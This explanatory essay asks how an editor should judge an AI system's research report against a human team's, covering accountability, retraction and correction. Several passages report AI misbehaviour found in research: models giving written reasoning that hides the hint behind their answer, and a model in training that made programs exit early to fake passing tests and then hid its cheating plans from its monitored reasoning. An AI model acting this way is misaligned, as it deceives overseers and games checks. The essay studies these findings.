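An AI system's account of its reasoning may not describe what led to its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving AI models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had produced.

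Both models are now well out of date, and the percentages may be quite different for a system that produces a report today. The test also used questions that a model can answer without writing much down. When a task is too long to do without written steps, the model is more likely to have relied on the steps it wrote.

The editor asking about the dishes, however, wants an explanation after the event. Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, give a small example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the calculations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn at school.

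People do this too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason. The university team may likewise sincerely believe that it dropped the three dishes because they looked contaminated, when the awkward readings had prompted it to look for contamination.

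It would therefore be unfair to reject the AI system's explanation as unreliable and accept the team's at face value. In both cases the editor should ask for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own reasons. If a dated note shows that someone marked the dishes as contaminated before taking the readings, the awkward readings can't have been the motive.

The tone of an answer is also a poor guide to its reliability. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they explored literature with AI tools. The tools sounded confident even when the evidence was uncertain, so the researchers found it harder to tell which outputs needed the most checking. The study is small and most participants were doctoral students, but an editor reading a fluent reply about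 missing dishes has the same problem.

### Papers that come with an agent

Some researchers have tried to build software that answers questions about a paper. *Interactive and Reliable AI Agents* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) presents Paper2Agent, a system for papers that describe a computational method. It finds the paper's code and sets up the software the code needs. One AI agent then turns the main methods into separate tools, and another tests the tools against the original results and revises them until their output matches. A reader can then ask a chatbot a question in plain English, and the chatbot runs the right tool and reports the output. Each tool links back to the source code.

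Their main test used AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how changes in DNA affect the activity of genes. The resulting agent correctly answered 15 questions from AlphaGenome's tutorial and 15 new ones. A general coding agent with access to the same code got 9 and 12 right. An answer counted as correct if it matched what people got by running the original code by hand, so the test shows that the agent reports the method's output accurately, but not that the method is right.

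The agent also disagreed with the paper, which had linked a DNA variant associated with cholesterol to two genes, *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. The agent preferred a third, *SORT1*, partly because the variant had a very high predicted effect on it, with a score of 0.99982. But the other two genes each scored 0.99998, so the scores slightly favour them. The agent's other reason, that *SORT1* makes a protein involved in releasing cholesterol particles, was better, and separate data from human livers gave some support to all three genes. Miao and colleagues see the disagreement as a strength, because readers can use such an agent to re-examine published conclusions. It also means that the agent isn't a stand-in for the authors. It can report what their method predicts, but not why they chose those two genes, unless they left a record.

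The Russian-language news article *Научные статьи превратили в ИИ-агентов, которые сами выполняют описанные в них исследования* (2026) reports on a larger trial, in which Paper2Agent turned 74 of 100 computational biology papers into agents, and 593 of the 599 tools it built passed their tests. The main obstacles were missing code or data, software that would no longer install, and programs that worked only on the original problem. Such an agent can therefore answer questions about a paper only to the extent that its authors released their code and data. The article adds that the system's developers don't regard it as a substitute for human checking.

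### What courts do when they cannot cross-examine the source

Courts have dealt with a similar problem for longer than editors have. American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement that someone made outside court, partly because the other side can't cross-examine that person. They usually hold that the rule doesn't cover machine output, because a machine isn't a person. The legal scholar Andrea Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that this leaves a gap. A jury may rely on a program's conclusion just as it relies on a witness's, and that conclusion may be wrong because of a design or data flaw that nobody in court can see.

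Roth suggests safeguards other than cross-examining the program, including letting the other side try different inputs before trial, disclosing the program's earlier outputs in the same case, and having the people who designed or ran it testify. A draft Federal Rule of Evidence, which the US judiciary published for comment in August 2025, takes a similar approach. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the standard for expert testimony, which calls for sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

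An editor can try different inputs too. She could have the AI system analyse readings from a compound known to do nothing, without telling it. If it again reports slower growth, she has learned more than she would from its explanation of the original analysis. Unlike a court, she can't order a company to give her access, but she can decline to print the report until it does.

### What to ask, whom to ask and which records to see

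The editor should put the same questions to both sources of the paired reports. She should ask about records first, because people can study an argument later but can't recreate a reading that nobody kept. Whoever answers should be able to point to the relevant record. A person who just passes her question to the AI system and sends back its reply adds nothing to that reply. Whether whoever answers should also take responsibility for the whole paper is a separate question.

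| What the editor needs to know | Who should be able to answer | Records that should support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly happened in the laboratory? | The person who handled the cells, or who ran the robot that did | The full protocol, batch numbers and dated instrument logs |
| Why are three dishes missing, and who decided to exclude them? | Whoever did the analysis, or anyone with the complete log | Readings from all forty dishes, and a dated note of the decision |
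| How many compounds and analyses came before this result? | The head of the team, or the operator of the AI system | A list of every run, including the failures |
| Where does each number in the paper come from? | Anyone with access to the files | Result files and the code that produced each number |
| Why does the conclusion follow, and what would overturn it? | A person who has studied the argument, whether or not they did the work | The written argument, and tests of other explanations |
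| Can someone repeat the analysis? | The team's analyst, or the developer of the AI system | Code and data and, for the AI system, the model version, instructions and settings |

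## Ask what reputational cost does to the reliability of a report

The university team behind the first of the paired reports has a reputation to lose if its work is careless, and the AI system doesn't. Fear of that loss may deter the team from releasing work it hasn't checked. Risking its reputation is also what economists call a signal, because it gives readers some evidence that the team believes its claims.

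The team's measured error rate already includes both effects, so they matter to the editor only if she doesn't know the rates or if something has changed since other laboratories measured them.

### Deterrence

An author who thinks only of self-interest will release unchecked work only if

*G* > *d* × *S*

where *G* is what the author gains by not checking, *d* is the chance that somebody catches the carelessness, and *S* is the penalty that follows.

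Suppose the university team could save three months by publishing without repeating its experiment. Reports of unrepeated experiments are wrong 20% of the time, other laboratories discover half of those errors, and a team that is caught loses a grant worth 24 months of work. So *d* is 10% and the expected penalty is 2.4 months. That is less than the three months saved, so the team skips the repeat. If journals made authors release all their data, other laboratories might discover 80% of the errors. Then *d* would be 16%, the expected penalty would be about 3.8 months, and the team would repeat the experiment. If repeating it cut the team's error rate from 20% to 10%, readers would benefit even if nobody ever lost a grant.

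A severe penalty has little effect if hardly anyone gets caught. If the chance of detection is 1%, the threat outweighs a saving of three months only when the team stands to lose more than 25 years of work. Detection is likely to be the weak point in practice, since scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments. The inequality also leaves out conscience. Many authors would check their work without any threat, so weak sanctions don't imply that most authors are careless.

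### Signalling

Authors often know better than readers how shaky their results are. Suppose a signed publication is worth three months of work to its author, other laboratories refute half of all false claims, and each refutation loses the author the equivalent of 24 months of work. An author who is 95% sure of a result expects to lose 0.6 months by signing it (5% × 50% × 24), so signing is worthwhile. An author who is only 60% sure expects to lose 4.8 months and holds the paper back. The break-even point is 75%, so a reader who sees a signature can infer that the author is at least 75% sure.

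A signature shows how confident the author is, but not whether the author is right, because an overconfident author signs as readily as a careful one. The signal also disappears if the penalty for an honest mistake is small. If a refuted author lost only four months, even an author certain that the result was false would expect to lose just two, and would still gain by publishing. Everyone would sign, so readers could not infer from a signature what its author believed.

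An AI system can't stake a reputation, but it can attach a probability to each claim, and readers can compare those probabilities with what happens. If 95% of the claims it labels "95% sure" turn out to be right, the label is more informative than an author's signature, which shows only that the author was confident enough to sign. This works only if somebody has kept a record of the labels and outcomes, and the system keeps using its labels in the same way.

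### What authors lose when they are wrong

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, studied biomedical researchers who had a paper retracted. Citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% compared with citations to the work of similar researchers. Citations fell more for eminent researchers than for less distinguished ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but not when it followed an honest mistake.

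Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found losses of a similar size across the sciences. After a retraction, citations to each of an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year, and the losses reached papers up to a decade old. But authors who had reported the error themselves saw no loss. Reporting it may have protected them, or the errors that authors report may be more innocent.

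Members of the same team may not share the penalty equally. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2013) found that eminent co-authors lost few citations after misconduct. This seems to contradict the finding that eminent researchers suffer more from misconduct. Both could be true if a scandal damages a famous scientist more than an obscure one, but readers mostly blame the student when a professor and a student write a paper together. That would weaken deterrence, because the professor usually decides whether the team can spend three more months repeating the work.

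Some authors stop publishing after a retraction. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, examined 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015, which had nearly 15,000 authors. About 45.9% of the authors left publishing around the time of the retraction. Leaving was more common among early-career researchers, after misconduct or plagiarism, and when the retraction drew attention online. The retraction did not necessarily cause all of these departures, since many young researchers publish a paper or two and then leave anyway. Authors who stayed tended to keep their less senior and less productive collaborators, but gained new ones with more impact.

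Most wrong findings never lead to a retraction, and being wrong seems to damage a scientist's reputation much less than a retraction does. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) surveyed 281 published scientists about imaginary cases in which a finding, sometimes their own, failed to replicate. According to Science News' *In science, a lack of replication shouldn't kill your reputation*, the results suggest that scientists overestimate the damage to their reputations. The respondents also thought better of colleagues who admitted being wrong than of those who defended the original result.

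For *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. They also found that people judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to a replication than by whether the first result was true. But the scientists in the surveys were imaginary, and a hiring committee may judge real ones less kindly.

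If honest errors really do this little damage to a team's reputation, readers can infer little from its signature about how sure the team is that the compound works. They can infer more about whether the team did the experiment it describes, since misconduct does more damage. But deterrence depends on what authors expect to lose, so authors who overestimate the penalty could be more careful than the real penalty would make them. They could also be slower to admit a mistake.

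### What careers and training reward

Researchers can lose their careers over misconduct, but they also advance by publishing. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, used a simulation to show how this could worsen research without anyone cheating. In their model, laboratories that put less effort into rigour publish more, but more of their positive results are false. New laboratories copy the methods of those that publish most, so over many generations effort falls and false findings multiply. Adding replications, and penalising laboratories whose findings fail them, slows the decline but doesn't stop it. A simulation can't measure how far this has happened in any real field, but it shows that having a reputation to lose is not enough to keep error rates low.

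Invented references are a sign that some accountable authors skip even easy checks. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a count in the Lancet that found at least one fabricated reference in 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and in 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The Lancet researchers suggest that uncritical use of AI writing tools may have contributed to the rise. Tay also cites a survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% of whom said they pasted in reference data without checking it.

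People had signed these papers, and some of them faced consequences. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that Cho Kyung-hyun, a well-known AI researcher, publicly apologised for invented references in a paper he had co-authored. Another author, whose study of China's space industry was retracted, received a three-year publication ban. A signature therefore doesn't guarantee that someone looked up the references. The figures don't show that most authors are careless, though, because 276 of every 277 papers in the 2026 count had no detected fabrications.

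An AI system has no career, so it doesn't need a quick publication to get a job. It therefore has neither *G* nor *S* of its own. The person who runs the system and the company that sells it may have plenty of both.

Training an AI model can have a similar effect to the selection in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Developers often score an AI model's attempts at a task and adjust it to produce more of what scored well. If the scorer can't tell a finished experiment from a convincing description of one, the training may favour the description. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a simple case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model they were training on programming tasks learned to make a program stop early and report success, so the tests of its code never ran.

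The researchers then penalised the model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, it learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but still often cheated. Penalising visible signs of cheating can thus lead a system to hide them, much as fear for a reputation can lead a scientist to hide a mistake. The experiment used programming tasks and an old model, so the editor can't infer from it how often a current system would misreport a cell experiment.

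### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, tried to deter careless use of AI by penalizing authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, announced the penalties on X. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model wrote, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. 404 Media quotes his examples of such evidence, which include invented references and a chatbot's leftover note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers.

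One offence is enough for arXiv to ban an author. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator must first flag the paper, a section chair must then confirm the evidence independently, and authors can appeal. Maruccia, writing for the technology site TechSpot, says they can do so before the ban becomes final. The policy doesn't forbid using AI. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director setting the same high threshold for suspension in July.

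Dietterich argued that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper". This reason for distrust is statistical, because authors who leave in an invented reference have probably skipped other checks too. It applies regardless of how much of the paper an AI system wrote, and it is no reason to distrust AI-produced research that somebody has checked.

Some people who investigate research fraud support the ban. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes it in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell papers to researchers. She says that science has many rules but few ways of enforcing them.

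In the same article, Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. He cites an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv every year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few, he argues, authors will have little incentive to change. In the inequality, the ban raises *S* but may leave *d* close to zero.

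arXiv's ban applies to every listed author, which ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* calls harsh on a team of hundreds in which one person added a false reference. It also points out that arXiv has no equivalent ban for poor evidence or illogical arguments. Futurism's *Check Your Work* describes a smaller group of academics who think authors should not be punished for what their AI tools invent. That would leave nobody with a reason to check. The complaint about large teams is stronger, though banning every author does give co-authors a reason to look at one another's work.

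A more serious weakness is that authors can remove the evidence without checking the science. Tay lists several programs that search a reference list for works that don't exist. An author can run one in minutes, delete the chatbot's remarks and submit an otherwise unread paper. Tay also warns that a real reference may not support the sentence that cites it. So the ban gives whoever signs the AI system's report for arXiv a good reason to look up its references, but hardly any reason to find out why three dishes are missing.

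By October 2026, arXiv had limited each author to two new papers per month. Gault (2026) reports that monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that a relatively small group of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time. The limit reduces how much an author can gain by producing papers in bulk, rather than increasing the penalty, and arXiv doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

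Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That total doesn't show that either measure failed, because it doesn't separate checked papers from unchecked ones, and more authors may have been submitting.

### Whether the error rate will stay the same

An error rate describes how a source performed under the conditions of the test. Even if laboratories found both rates to be 10% last year, the editor still has to ask whether that rate applies to the reports on her desk. A defender of accountability can say that the university team's reputation is at stake in every new project. If the team moves to an unfamiliar type of cell, it still has a reason to check carefully for mistakes, even if no journal has a rule about that type of cell. An AI system will check as carefully only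 if its training or instructions lead it to.

That is a real advantage, but it doesn't guarantee a stable human error rate. Authors already had reputations to lose in 2023, and the share of biomedical papers with fabricated references still rose about tenfold by early 2026. If AI writing tools contributed, as the Lancet researchers suspect, it was probably by making unchecked text much quicker to produce. An editor who relied on the 2023 figure would have greatly underestimated the share in early 2026.

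An AI system can be steadier than a human team in some respects, since a fixed version of it doesn't make more errors because a grant is about to run out. But a new operator can change the error rate without changing the system. In the earlier example, one in ten of the compounds it tests works, and the system reports 81% of those and 1% of the useless ones. Suppose a new operator has it test every compound five times and releases a report if any of the five tests shows slower growth. If chance errors in the tests are independent, the system will report almost all the working compounds, but also 4.9% of the useless ones. Out of 10,000 compounds, that makes about 1,000 correct reports and 441 false ones, so the error rate rises from 10% to about 31%.

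Some human teams do the same thing. What matters is whether the person who chose the five tests would lose reputation if anyone found out. An operator faces that risk only if they sign the report rather than release it anonymously.

The developer's reputation gives only limited protection against false reports. A company whose system writes 100,000 reports a year would lose customers if a third of the reports were wrong, so it has good reason to find and fix widespread faults. It can also fix a fault in every copy of the system at once. But one false report about tumour cells will hardly affect its sales, and it can blame the operator's instructions. It also has most reason to improve the system on the tests that customers see. The editor can give some weight to the developer's reputation when she judges the system's usual performance, but much less when an unknown operator has used the system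 in an unusual way.

She can test an AI system's stability more directly than a team's, because the system can start afresh each time. Someone with access could give it the same old data under different instructions, including one that says the sponsor hopes for a positive result, and count how many useless compounds it reports under each. Repeating the test after each version change would show whether the old error rate still applies to the analysis.

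If the editor can't find out how the operator used the system, she can adjust her credence for that doubt. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that the report came from an operator who tested each compound five times and kept any positive result. The chance that the report is wrong is then about 14% (80% × 10% + 20% × 31%), and her credence should be about 86% instead of 90%. If the log shows that the system tested the compound once, under the same instructions the laboratories used to measure its error rate, she should go back to 90%.

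## Find out who will correct or withdraw the work if it is wrong

If the editor prints reports that are each 90% likely to be right, about one in ten will be wrong, and the harm those do depends on how long other researchers rely on them. A university team can withdraw its own paper, but an AI system working without close supervision won't return to an old paper unless somebody tells it to, and the person who ran it may have moved on. The AI system's errors can therefore do much more harm than the team's, even if both are wrong equally often.

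### How a correction happens

Suppose the editor has printed both of the paired reports, and the three dishes missing from each would have overturned its result. Before readers stop relying on either paper, someone has to notice the problem, someone has to investigate it, and someone with authority over the published record has to issue a notice that reaches the people who use the finding.

Outsiders can find an error without the author's help. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports an AI check of 50 theorem statements from a leading journal. In seven papers, the theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, found 11 defects in the computer calculations behind a published proof. The theorem may still be true, but those calculations don't prove it.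 The defects appear in both the preprint and the journal version, so peer review did not remove them.

Warning signs that a program can check for are less useful. One is a reference to an already retracted paper. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, followed 10.5 million biomedical papers and found that journals later retracted those with such a reference almost nine times as often as the rest. But 84% of the papers that journals later retracted had no such reference, so a program that looked only for this sign would miss them.

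An author may also know about faults that no reader could find in the paper. If a student on the university team learns that the incubator was running too warm that month, she can tell the journal. A technician who worked for the AI system's operator might know of the same fault in the experiment behind the other report, but might not know that a paper exists.

A missing author causes the most difficulty during an investigation. When a reader complains about the dishes, the editor asks for the readings from all forty dishes. If the team has them, a statistician can redo the analysis in an afternoon. Otherwise, another laboratory has to repeat the experiment, or the question remains unresolved.

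When someone suspects an error, good records can replace much of the help an author would give. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an apparent error in one of the proofs that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The typeset source showed a bar over a symbol that had been lost when software extracted the text from the PDF, so anyone with the source file could have resolved the question.

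A journal editor can issue a retraction notice alone. According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the editor should always make the final decision unless she is compromised or has a conflict of interest, and the purpose of a retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish the authors. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* says that authors should ideally sign a paper's retraction, but it lets the editor sign alone if they can't or won't. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that, according to COPE, editors should not delay a retraction because authors or institutions fail to cooperate or reply promptly.

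The editor still needs evidence that the paper is unreliable. If she can't get enough, COPE advises her to consider an expression of concern, which warns readers about a serious unresolved doubt and can be permanent. If nobody kept the AI system's data, its report might stay in print under such a warning for years, even though she has full power to withdraw it. She could instead retract it because nobody is accountable for it, but that wouldn't settle whether the compound works.

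Journals, databases and the researchers who cite a work are mostly responsible for telling later users that it has been corrected or retracted. The ICMJE asks journals to link the retraction notice and the article to each other and to label every version of the article as retracted. Other papers that relied on the work may also need correction. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, COPE's grounds for retracting a systematic review include conclusions that rely on retracted work.

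### How well correction works for human research

Good figures on who starts a retraction are hard to find. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* covers 748 retractions in which a conflict of interest was at least part of the reason, and 50.7% of them also involved an investigation by the journal or publisher. This suggests that journals do much of the work behind retractions themselves, although other kinds of retraction may be different, and an investigation can begin with a tip from a reader or the author.

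Retractions usually take more than a year. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median time from publication to retraction was 18 months, and 18% of the papers took more than five years. The median was 13 months for papers with data errors and 18 months for those involving misconduct. In nursing, honest errors took longer than misconduct. According to *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, the averages were 2.33 years and 1.42 years, largely because publishers withdrew many papers in 2023 that had come out only the year before. Retracting papers in batches can evidently be quicker than waiting for individual complaints.

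All these figures make the system look faster than it is, because they include only papers that a journal did retract and leave out false findings that nobody has noticed. Delays also look shorter for recent papers, since a paper from 2024 can't yet have waited ten years. This may be a large part of why *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports much shorter delays for newer papers.

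Many researchers don't seem to know when a paper has been retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper at least one calendar year after its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, mentioned the retraction. Authors also cited the papers in much the same way as before the retraction.

Newer studies also found that many retracted papers continue to be cited. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The citation database he used had flagged nearly all of the sample as retracted, so anyone who looked the papers up there could have known. Mohasel Arjomandi compared retracted papers with others from the same journal and year. The retracted papers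 received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others before retraction and 0.47 times as many two years afterwards, which was still about two citations per paper.

Some of those citations are harmless, since a researcher may mention a paper in passing without using its results. News of a retraction also spreads further when the paper is famous. In one earlier study that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 72% of later references to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism acknowledged the retraction. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that highly cited papers lose a larger share of their citations than little-cited ones. A report on one compound in one type of tumour cell is unlikely to get that kind of attention.

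Journals could make retractions easier to spot. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, which covers ear, nose and throat medicine, found that only 44.4% of retracted articles had both a linked notice and a "retracted" watermark.

AI systems that later use a paper may also miss its correction. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. These figures come from an AI model's reading of the text, with little human review. He also showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version about half the time. With dates and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected version at least 99% of the time. The experiment didn't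 involve retracted science, but it suggests that a model can use a correction notice if someone gives it one.

### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Suppose two sources each produce 1,000 findings, of which 100 are wrong, and each wrong finding misleads two research projects a year until someone corrects it. The total number of misled projects is

wrong findings × projects misled per year × years until correction

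Both sources have a 10% error rate. If the first source's corrections take two years, as they might when authors respond and journals act, its errors mislead 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 projects. If nobody looks after the second source's work and corrections take six years, its errors mislead 1,200.

To do as little harm as the first source, the second would need an error rate of about 3.3%. An editor who compares only error rates can therefore miss a difference that matters as much as a threefold change in reliability. The difference can also favour AI. If an operator can recall, within six months of publication, everything that a faulty version of its system produced, the total falls to 100 misled projects.

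The time it takes to correct an error should affect whether the editor accepts a report, but not how likely the editor thinks it is to be true. On average, each report the editor prints will mislead 0.1 projects if correction takes six months, 0.4 if it takes two years, and 1.2 if it takes six years.

The example assumes that a correction stops all the harm at once, which the citation figures contradict. Suppose a correction cuts the number of misled projects from two a year to 0.7, roughly in line with the fall in citations that Mohasel Arjomandi found. Over the ten years after publication, the totals are 960 misled projects with correction after two years, 1,480 after six years and 765 after six months. The slowest source still does the most harm, but only about one and a half times as much as the first source instead of three times, so speed matters less when few people hear about the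 correction.

The harm may also come early or late. A surprising result might mislead ten projects in its first few months and hardly any after that, so even a correction within two years would come too late. If an editor expects many laboratories to act immediately on the tumour result, repeating the experiment before publication is more useful than a promise to correct the paper afterwards.

### When nobody looks after the work

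AI-produced work is orphaned when no one is left to receive a complaint about it or act on one. The operator might have posted the report under a project name and then closed the project. The developer might not know that anyone used its model to write a paper. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download usually has no list of what people produce with it.

Human-written papers can also be left with no one to correct them, when authors die, change careers or stop answering their mail. But a paper with eight authors has eight people who might reply, and their university may still have the notebooks. An AI system's operator can be a single person with a rented computer. This is a difference of degree, and it depends much more on the operator than on the system.

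After a developer fixes a fault in an AI system, its new reports will be better, but the old ones will stay in the journals with the same wrong numbers until someone identifies them and tells the editors.

### How OpenAI corrected a proof

Developers sometimes correct the output of their systems in public. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not published (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They invited people to try AI systems on the problems and published their own solutions on 13 February. OpenAI posted ten attempts by an internal model early the next day. Its chief scientist said that six of them had "a high chance of being correct", but mathematicians were already pointing to possible holes in at least one of the six (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are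 mixed*).

In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said it had initially thought its attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but by 20 February it believed the attempt was wrong. It named five other attempts that still had a high chance of being correct. The correction came within a week, far sooner than a typical retraction.

OpenAI credited the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Paul Nelson, who set the second problem, wrote the commentary on it, which covers earlier trials with publicly available models, not OpenAI's submission. The problem is to decide whether a single function works for every case in a large family. In some trials, the model used a different function for each case, which is a much easier problem with a known solution. In the best trial, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found a suitable function but then had to show that a certain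 integral wasn't zero, and its method could not work.

So outsiders did most of the noticing and investigating, and the model played no part in the correction that OpenAI describes. The company made a public statement under its own name, though it had no formal duty to do so, because the organisers didn't grade the first round, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). They did grade the second round, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that each of the 39 submissions in that round received at least two reports from expert referees. A wrong proof there would have been on record whether or not its developer admitted the mistake.

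The case was unusually favourable to correction because specialists already had the right answers, many people were watching, and a well-known company had claimed the attempts as its own. The company had also limited the damage in advance by saying the attempts were likely, but not certain, to be correct. Even with this kind of attention, a developer's own checks can miss mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which presents a proof-checking tool, reports that the tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven later OpenAI preprints, although their main conclusions survived revision.

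Nobody already knows the correct result of the tumour experiment. If the AI system's report on the experiment is wrong, a developer's willingness to admit mistakes will be of little use until another laboratory repeats the work and tells the developer what it found.

### Recall by model version

When AI-produced errors share a cause, finding one makes the others easier to find. In the earlier example of errors that come in batches, a fault spoiled 37% of the reports in 27% of the batches. Out of 1,000 reports, 270 would come from faulty versions of the system, and 100 of those would be wrong. If every report states which version produced it, an editor or operator can identify the 270 immediately and need not recheck the other 730.

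Retracting all 270 reports would remove more true findings than false ones, because 170 of them would be right. It would be better to attach an expression of concern to each report and then recheck it. If the 100 errors were spread evenly over all versions, the version number wouldn't help narrow the recall, which would have to cover all 1,000 reports.

Journals already do something similar with human papers. According to Mohasel Arjomandi, retractions linked to paper mills rose from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023. COPE's guidance now covers batch retractions, and Retraction Watch reports that each notice should state that the article belongs to an affected group. Authors who had no part in the fraud should be offered a fresh review before their papers are retracted. The ICMJE also warns editors not to assume that a fraudulent author's other papers are valid, and suggests asking the author's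 institution to vouch for them.

A paper mill doesn't publish a list of its customers, so investigators have to work out which papers belong together from clues such as fake reviewers. An AI system's operator could keep a list of the reports it produced. But recalling faulty reports would require several parties to share what they know. The developer may be the first to learn that a version is faulty, the operator knows which reports came from it, and the journals know which ones they printed. A recall also brings bad publicity, so a company may be as tempted to delay it as a scientist who fears for their career is to delay a retraction.

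An operator with complete records and a willingness to use them could therefore achieve the six months in the example, but only if someone discovered the fault quickly. A subtle fault could go unnoticed for years in every copy of the system.

The editor can find out which of these situations she is in before she prints the AI system's report. She should ask for the exact model version and print it in the paper, ask whether the operator has a list of the other reports from that version, and find out who would receive a complaint in five years. A promise to cooperate later is worth little, because authors often fail to share data they have promised. She should have the readings from all forty dishes and the complete log placed in a public archive before publication, so that someone else can investigate if the operator disappears. Making the same request of the university team would protect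 readers if that team stopped responding.

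## Decide whether a report with no person behind it gives less reason to believe

Suppose the editor gets equally good answers from both sources about the three missing dishes. Both have put their records in a public archive and arranged for someone to correct the paper if it is wrong. She thinks each of the paired reports is 90% likely to be true. The remaining difference is that people vouched for the team's report and nobody vouched for the AI system's. Arguments from the philosophy of testimony, law and science suggest that this could matter even when both sources are wrong equally often.

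### What a reader gets from being told

Supporters of the "assurance view" of testimony think that if a friend tells you it's noon, treating her remark like a clock reading and asking how often she is right about the time leaves out what she did. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that a speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of her statement, and that this makes it a reason to believe. He thinks this kind of reason is essentially different from ordinary evidence. Moran calls what the speaker offers a "guarantee" (quoted by Sanford Goldberg).

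Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, explains how this could work by distinguishing telling someone a thing from merely asserting it where they can hear. Your friend tells you that it's noon if you recognise that she means to give you a right to believe it, and means to do so through that recognition. You accept the right by trusting her. A passer-by who overhears has only evidence of what she thinks.

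In his example, a man named Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother. If he tells her so, she can demand his reasons, and they will have a row. So he remarks, as if to himself, that some of the things she said seemed a bit cruel. Anna may reach the same conclusion either way, but he gives her the right to make him justify it only if he tells her.

Hinchman compares trusting a speaker with trusting your own memory. If you remember eating cereal this morning, you can reasonably believe you did without first checking how good your memory is, as long as it is in fact reliable about such things. In the same way, a hearer can reasonably believe a speaker without evidence that the speaker is reliable. But trusting a speaker doesn't entitle the hearer to believe them if they are untrustworthy, or if the hearer ought to know there is reason to doubt them.

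He counts a journal's readers among the people a writer can address, so the university team can tell the editor that its compound works. If an AI system can't tell anybody anything, its report is more like Stephen's remark. The editor can use the report as evidence, but nobody has invited her to trust them.

This would matter most if she had no track record for either source. On Hinchman's view, she could then believe the team on trust if it was trustworthy, but she would need positive evidence of reliability before believing the AI system. That favours human authors, though perhaps less than it seems to, because she can't tell from a signature which unknown teams are trustworthy, and so which ones she may believe on trust.

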